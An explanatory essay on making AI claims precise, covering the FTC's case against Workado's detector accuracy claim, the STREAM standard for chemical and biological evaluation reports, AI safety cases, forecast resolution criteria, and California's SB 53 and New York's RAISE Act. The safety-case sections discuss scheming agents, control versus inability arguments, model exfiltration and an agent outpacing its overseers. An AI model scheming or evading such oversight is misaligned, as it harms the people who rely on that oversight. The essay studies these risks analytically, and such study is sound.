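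The difference matters to users. According to the complaint, a customer checking AI-written marketing copy would do barely better than by tossing a coin. That is fair for someone who submits only AI-written text, but a coin would also wrongly flag half of all human writing. If the 74.5% and the 53.2% come from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human texts (it passed 2 × 74.5 − 53.2 = 95.8%), which would make it much better than a coin for a student worried about a false accusation.

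*Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, by the students Sivesind and Winje, reports 98.2% accuracy for a model trained only on abstracts. It accurately labels the result "in-domain", meaning that the test used the same kind of text as the training. The students also published models trained on Wikipedia introductions. Workado used the model trained only on abstracts, but advertised its detector as trained on Wikipedia and blog posts.

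To rewrite Workado's claim, we can take its parts one at a time.

| Part of the claim | Workado's advertisement | What the evidence supported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure | "98.3% accuracy" | Share of texts sorted correctly into human and AI-written |
| Population | "your content" | Research abstracts |
| Conditions | Text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude, Bard and others | Text from ChatGPT, in the developers' own test |
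| Date | None given for the test | Results published in 2023 |
| Exclusions | None | Marketing copy, and text from other AI programs |

An honest advertisement could then have read as follows.

> In tests its developers published in 2023, the model behind this tool correctly classified 98% of research abstracts as human-written or ChatGPT-written. On non-academic text, it classified at most 74.5% correctly and identified 53% of the AI-written passages. We have not tested it on marketing copy, or on text from GPT-4, Claude or Bard.

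Few marketers would pay $49 a month for that, which suggests how much the product's appeal depended on the bold reading.

### Which reading a seller answers for

The complaint doesn't describe a customer who challenged the 98% or a reply that fell back on research abstracts, and the FTC didn't need either. In a policy statement, the FTC (1983) listed three elements of deception, which don't include intent. A statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead, the consumers it is likely to mislead must be acting reasonably, and it must be material, meaning likely to affect their choices.

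If an advertisement conveys two meanings to reasonable consumers and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Workado could not have escaped liability by pointing out that its tool was 98% accurate on abstracts. This spares a critic much of the work of diagnosing a motte-and-bailey, because a seller who has misled people is at fault before any retreat to the true meaning.

The rule also protects sellers from critics who choose the boldest possible reading. For example, the FTC says a bakery isn't liable because an unrepresentative few believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The FTC also generally doesn't pursue boasts that ordinary people don't take seriously, or honest opinions whose basis consumers understand. But it did not accept "electronic miracle" as a mere boast about a television antenna, because the company's other exaggerated claims would lead people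 to believe the phrase. A figure like 98.3% is even harder to excuse as a boast, because readers are likely to assume it was measured.

The FTC judges an advertisement aimed at a particular group by how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. If the translation company had advertised only to professional translators, the chart labelled as a news test might have been enough to limit the claim. It might not be enough for the general public, because many people read only the headline, and accurate details in the text don't necessarily correct a misleading one. Telling the truth later doesn't necessarily help either if the seller first got the customer's attention by deception, so the company's careful reply to the law firm on 14 March would not excuse the advertisement of 2 March.

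Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC approved the final order 3–0. It forbids Workado to make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time, and requires it to email eligible customers about the settlement. Like a good retraction, the email reaches people who may have relied on the claim. The proposed terms, described in the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), also require Workado to post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim. Readers could then compare the claim with the test behind it without having to ask for the evidence. The terms include no fine and apply only to one company and one type of product.

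The FTC's rule is also about people choosing products, so it works well for advertisements but poorly for an executive's forecast or a developer's account of whether its model could help someone make a weapon.

### What evaluation reports leave out

Developers usually report tests for weapons-related abilities in system cards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for the sections on chemical and biological benchmarks. Its 28 criteria fall into six categories, ranging from the threat a test is meant to detect to the conclusions the developer draws. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to judge a report. Several of its criteria settle points that could otherwise be read in two ways.

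| What the report should state | The ambiguity this settles |
| --- | --- |
| The exact model version, and which safeguards were active | Whether the result describes the product on sale |
| The number of runs, with a measure of uncertainty | Whether a score is typical or lucky |
| How people scored, and who they were | What "expert level" means |
| Which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out | Whether any score could have changed the conclusion |
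| What would falsify the conclusion, and whether the developer registered this in advance | Whether the developer chose the standard after seeing the results |

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the standard. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one report and eight were fully met by at least one. No single test came close to that combined record. The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, compared with 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

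None of the three reports met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, a full account of how the testers got the best performance out of the model, or specific conditions under which the developer would abandon its conclusion. Without such conditions, a developer that concludes "the risk is low" can keep that conclusion after a bad result by saying that the test was never decisive.

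The companies hadn't broken any promise, because all three reports came out before the standard did. Reed and colleagues also chose reports that were among the most detailed of their time, so the rest of the industry probably did worse. The scoring involved some discretion, and all three reviewers had helped to write STREAM. But two of them scored most of the tests separately, the whole group discussed disagreements, and they invited the companies to object before finalising the scores.

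One of their examples shows how a test's format can determine which claim looks true. In the Virology Capabilities Test, a model has to find what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. In the o3 report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which would support the claim that o3 was no better at this dangerous skill. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. When the test's makers used their harder version, in which a model has to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Both comparisons are accurate, but the easier version may have hidden the improvement. The makers published their recommended method only later, so OpenAI couldn't have followed it, but it could have said that its format was easier and might hide differences between models.

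The Gemini report had a different gap. It compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with people, so readers learned that it had improved and not whether it had reached a worrying level. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the other three. (Even this comparison is imperfect, because on the virology test the people had taken the harder version.)

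### How a safety case ties a claim to its evidence

Readers of a well-written report may still disagree about whether a model is safe to release, however well or badly it did on the tests. Someone has to connect the results to a conclusion about safety. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) proposed a six-step method for this, adapted from one that six British industries already used.

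1. The developer describes the AI system, its supporting software and staff, and the setting in which it will operate.
2. It replaces "won't cause a catastrophe" with specific outcomes to rule out, such as someone copying the model out of the company's servers.
3. It justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that outside companies will follow the terms of service.
4. It divides the system into smaller parts.
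5. It argues that each part is unlikely to cause one of those outcomes alone.
6. It argues the same for the parts acting together.

The result is a tree with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it, and evidence at the bottom. If a test turns out to be unsound, a critic can follow the branches up to see which claims have lost their support. Clymer and colleagues also recommended that reviewers consider a "risk case" arguing the opposite, and that auditors withdraw approval if later evidence undermines the argument.

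"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" sorts arguments for safety into four types. An inability argument holds that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument holds that it could not do so with the safeguards in place. A trustworthiness argument holds that it could but won't, and a deference argument relies on the judgement of credible AI advisers. "Our model is safe" could mean any of these. The difference matters to a company that buys the model without the developer's safeguards, because an inability argument would still apply but a control argument would not.

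Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, imagined a company called RobotCorp that wanted to use an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for robots that work beside people. RobotCorp hoped to rely on a real safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. But the claim covered only use inside Google and assumed Google's own oversight. Barrett and colleagues thought it was arguably a control case presented as an inability case. They also took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion in damage, while RobotCorp wanted to avoid losses above $10 million and any deaths.

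The safety case also contained substitutions, which replace a claim that is hard to support with an easier one. One went roughly as follows.

- The claim needed was that an AI agent under oversight designed for people can't cause unacceptable harm unless it is as stealthy as the most capable humans.
- The claim offered in its place was that human employees under such oversight can't cause that harm.
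- The link between them was that AI systems resemble people in the relevant ways.

Without its third line, this argument would be "Motte, therefore Bailey". Because that line is written down, a critic can dispute it, for instance by pointing out that an AI agent may act faster than its overseers can respond.

Every safety case contains simplifications, so a substitution isn't a fault in itself. Barrett and colleagues ask whether it is "true enough" for the decision. They examined four substitutions from the Google DeepMind case and accepted none. Three lacked enough evidence, and they had already replaced the fourth. They kept one withdrawn assumption in RobotCorp's document, but marked it as withdrawn and pointed to its replacement, which makes the retraction very clear.

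The exercise is limited evidence that the method works. RobotCorp doesn't exist, a team of four played its staff over 12 weeks, and most of the evidence for its new safeguards was still "to be gathered". The team also changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund more work on the safeguards. This was an honest response to a weak argument, because they recorded the change instead of defending the smaller decision as if it were the original.

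### What a safety case still leaves open

RobotCorp's main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. The team split this allowance between harms that involve human malice (1 in 20,000), the agent's mistakes (1 in 40,000) and its scheming (1 in 40,000), which add up to the total. But they then assigned the whole scheming allowance to harm through the robots' software, leaving nothing for an agent that attacks the company's own systems. Readers can spot this problem only because the team wrote the numbers down, and the team acknowledges that how to divide the scheming allowance isn't settled.

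The time period is ambiguous too. The main claim covers three months, but the definition of unacceptable harm covers the lifetime of the products. If the agent writes faulty code in its second month and a robot injures two people a year later, the claim has failed on one reading, but on the other the injuries happened too late to count. Other teams are likely to leave similar ambiguities, since this team was looking for them and still left one in its first sentence.

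Precise numbers can also hide a lack of evidence. The team admits that nobody derived the 1 in 10,000 target or assessed how confident anyone should be in it. "Basic situational awareness", a central term in the argument they inherited, had no definition that would settle whether a model had it. A very consistent case can be a bad sign if the consistency comes from excluding awkward facts or drawing the system's boundary too tightly.

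"We have a safety case" may mean that a convincing argument exists, or only that a document does. A company that says this in public should therefore quote the case's main claim, including its setting, period and threshold for harm, and say who reviewed the case.

### Forecasts that can fail

Forecasts also need their meaning fixed before the outcome is known. Resolution criteria are written rules that set out what will count as a forecast coming true, who will decide, and on what evidence. Amodei's forecast about AI writing 90% of code had none, so when it came due, people could choose between several codebases and ways of counting.

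Suppose the translation company predicts that "AI will do most contract translation within two years". Its resolution criteria might look like this.

| Question | Rule fixed in advance |
| --- | --- |
| Which contracts? | Commercial contracts translated between English and German at 50 named law firms |
| What counts as AI doing it? | Nobody changes more than 5% of the words before the firm uses the translation |
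| How much is "most"? | More than half of all pages |
| Who decides, and when? | An outside auditor, from the firms' records for November 2028 |
| What if records are missing? | The forecast fails if fewer than 40 firms supply them |
| How likely is it? | 70% |

The rule about missing records is easy to forget, and it matters most when the forecaster controls the data. Without it, a company could keep its forecast from being judged wrong by not publishing the count.

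These criteria are clear, but they could still mislead. If the firms stopped checking their translations to save money, nobody would change any words, and the forecast would come true even if the translations were terrible. It would help to have translators rate the quality without knowing which versions came from AI. Each such addition makes the forecast longer and more expensive to judge, so forecasters can't add every test and should choose the measure closest to what their audience cares about.

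STREAM applies some of this discipline to safety reports, since its criteria include predictions of near-term performance and conditions that would falsify a conclusion.

### California and New York

Two US states now regulate what developers say about catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, bars a developer of a frontier model from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and may not mislead people about whether they are following it.

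The law doesn't apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. If a developer wrongly announces that its model can't help a novice make a biological weapon, this exception covers the announcement only if it meets both conditions.

- One ran thorough tests, found nothing and believed the results. The exception probably protects it.
- One believed the claim sincerely but had never tested it. It acted in good faith, but probably not reasonably.
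- One had sound published tests and an unpublished result that pointed the other way. It can hardly claim good faith.

The exception is more lenient than the FTC's rule, under which an honest seller can still be liable. According to the California State Assembly, legislators added the exception by amendment and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

SB 53 doesn't define "misleading", so it is unclear whose reading counts. A court might ask how ordinary people would take a statement, as the FTC does, or how a specialist reader of system cards would. The ban applies to exaggerated warnings as well as reassurance, so in principle a developer could break it by overstating the danger of its own model to make it sound powerful. But the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, covering only certain incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than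 $1 billion in damage. A false claim that a chatbot gives safe medical doses, or that an AI system can replace an engineer, falls outside that definition.

A large developer can also face a penalty for failing to follow its own framework. This gives a voluntary promise some legal force, but the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore enforces the weak reading of a promise like the pause in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which is that the company will follow whatever rules it currently has. Having to publish a justification still makes it harder to drop a promise quietly.

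New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is similar. The New York State Senate lists it as taking effect on 1 January 2027, and the table uses the amended text from the same source.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Banned, with the good-faith exception | The same |
| Reporting a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of establishing or reasonably believing that it happened |
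| Registration | None | Large developers file a statement with a state office and renew it at least every two years |
| Maximum penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

According to the National Law Review, an earlier version of the RAISE Act banned knowing falsehoods, misleading statements and omissions only in documents that the law itself required. The amended ban has no such limit, so it could apply to an interview or an advertisement. But the maximum fines fell from $10 million and $30 million to the present amounts, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

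In both states only the attorney general can seek these penalties, so a misled customer can't sue under either law. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reports that New York's attorney general announced on 17 November a unit to enforce the act. Outsiders may struggle to check a suspicious statement because developers can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, and their incident reports are exempt from public-records laws. Developers do have to describe and justify the redactions.

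Neither state requires anything as detailed as STREAM. Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, which they can do in a system card. A summary could meet that requirement and still omit the test format that made o3 look no better than o1.

### The costs of precision

A developer can mislead buyers with a precise claim by choosing which result to report after seeing them all. Suppose a text detector is 75% accurate on every kind of writing, and its developer tests it on 20 kinds with 100 samples each. The results will vary by chance, and the best of the 20 will average about 83%. The claim "83% accurate on product reviews, March 2027" would state the measure, population and date correctly, but buyers would still expect too much. The developer should choose the kind of writing before running the test, or report all 20 results.

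Once a measure is fixed, people also work to improve their score on it. A company that has promised that a certain share of its code will be AI-written can reach that share by generating code nobody needs. Changing the measure regularly makes this harder, but it also makes years harder to compare and gives the company another chance to pick a flattering measure.

Details also make a claim longer to read. The honest version of Workado's advertisement is three sentences long, and many customers would stop after "98%". The most important limit should therefore go next to the number, as in "98% on research abstracts", with the rest on a page that buyers can easily find. In safety reports, some details could help an attacker, and publishing test questions can let them leak into the training data of later models. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example with the dangerous parts removed,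 so that readers could learn a lot without seeing the whole test.

The more serious worry about penalties is that a developer can avoid false statements by making no checkable ones. Suppose a company's lawyers think that a specific statement about risk has a 2% chance of leading to a $1 million penalty. The expected cost is $20,000, plus legal fees and bad publicity, while saying "we take safety extremely seriously" costs nothing. An executive might then decide not to say publicly that next year's model may be able to help with a biological attack, and governments would lose a useful warning.

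The same penalty may be too small to stop a profitable lie. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's sales. A law with modest fines could therefore lead careful companies to say less without stopping dishonest ones from lying. Larger fines would deter lies better but would also give companies more reason to stay silent. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so it is too early to know how strong either effect is.

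The good-faith exception should reduce the pressure to stay silent. A forecast that gives an event a 70% probability isn't false just because the event doesn't happen, and a developer that published its reasons at the time would have good evidence that it was honest and reasonable. Regulators could say this explicitly, which would give cautious lawyers less reason to delete such forecasts.

Required disclosures help more because developers can't choose to say nothing. Both states already penalise large developers that fail to publish a framework or a summary of their risk assessments. They could also require each summary to include a short list of facts, including the model version, the test format, the number of runs and the result that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Having to state that result would make it much harder for a developer to claim later that the test was never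 decisive.
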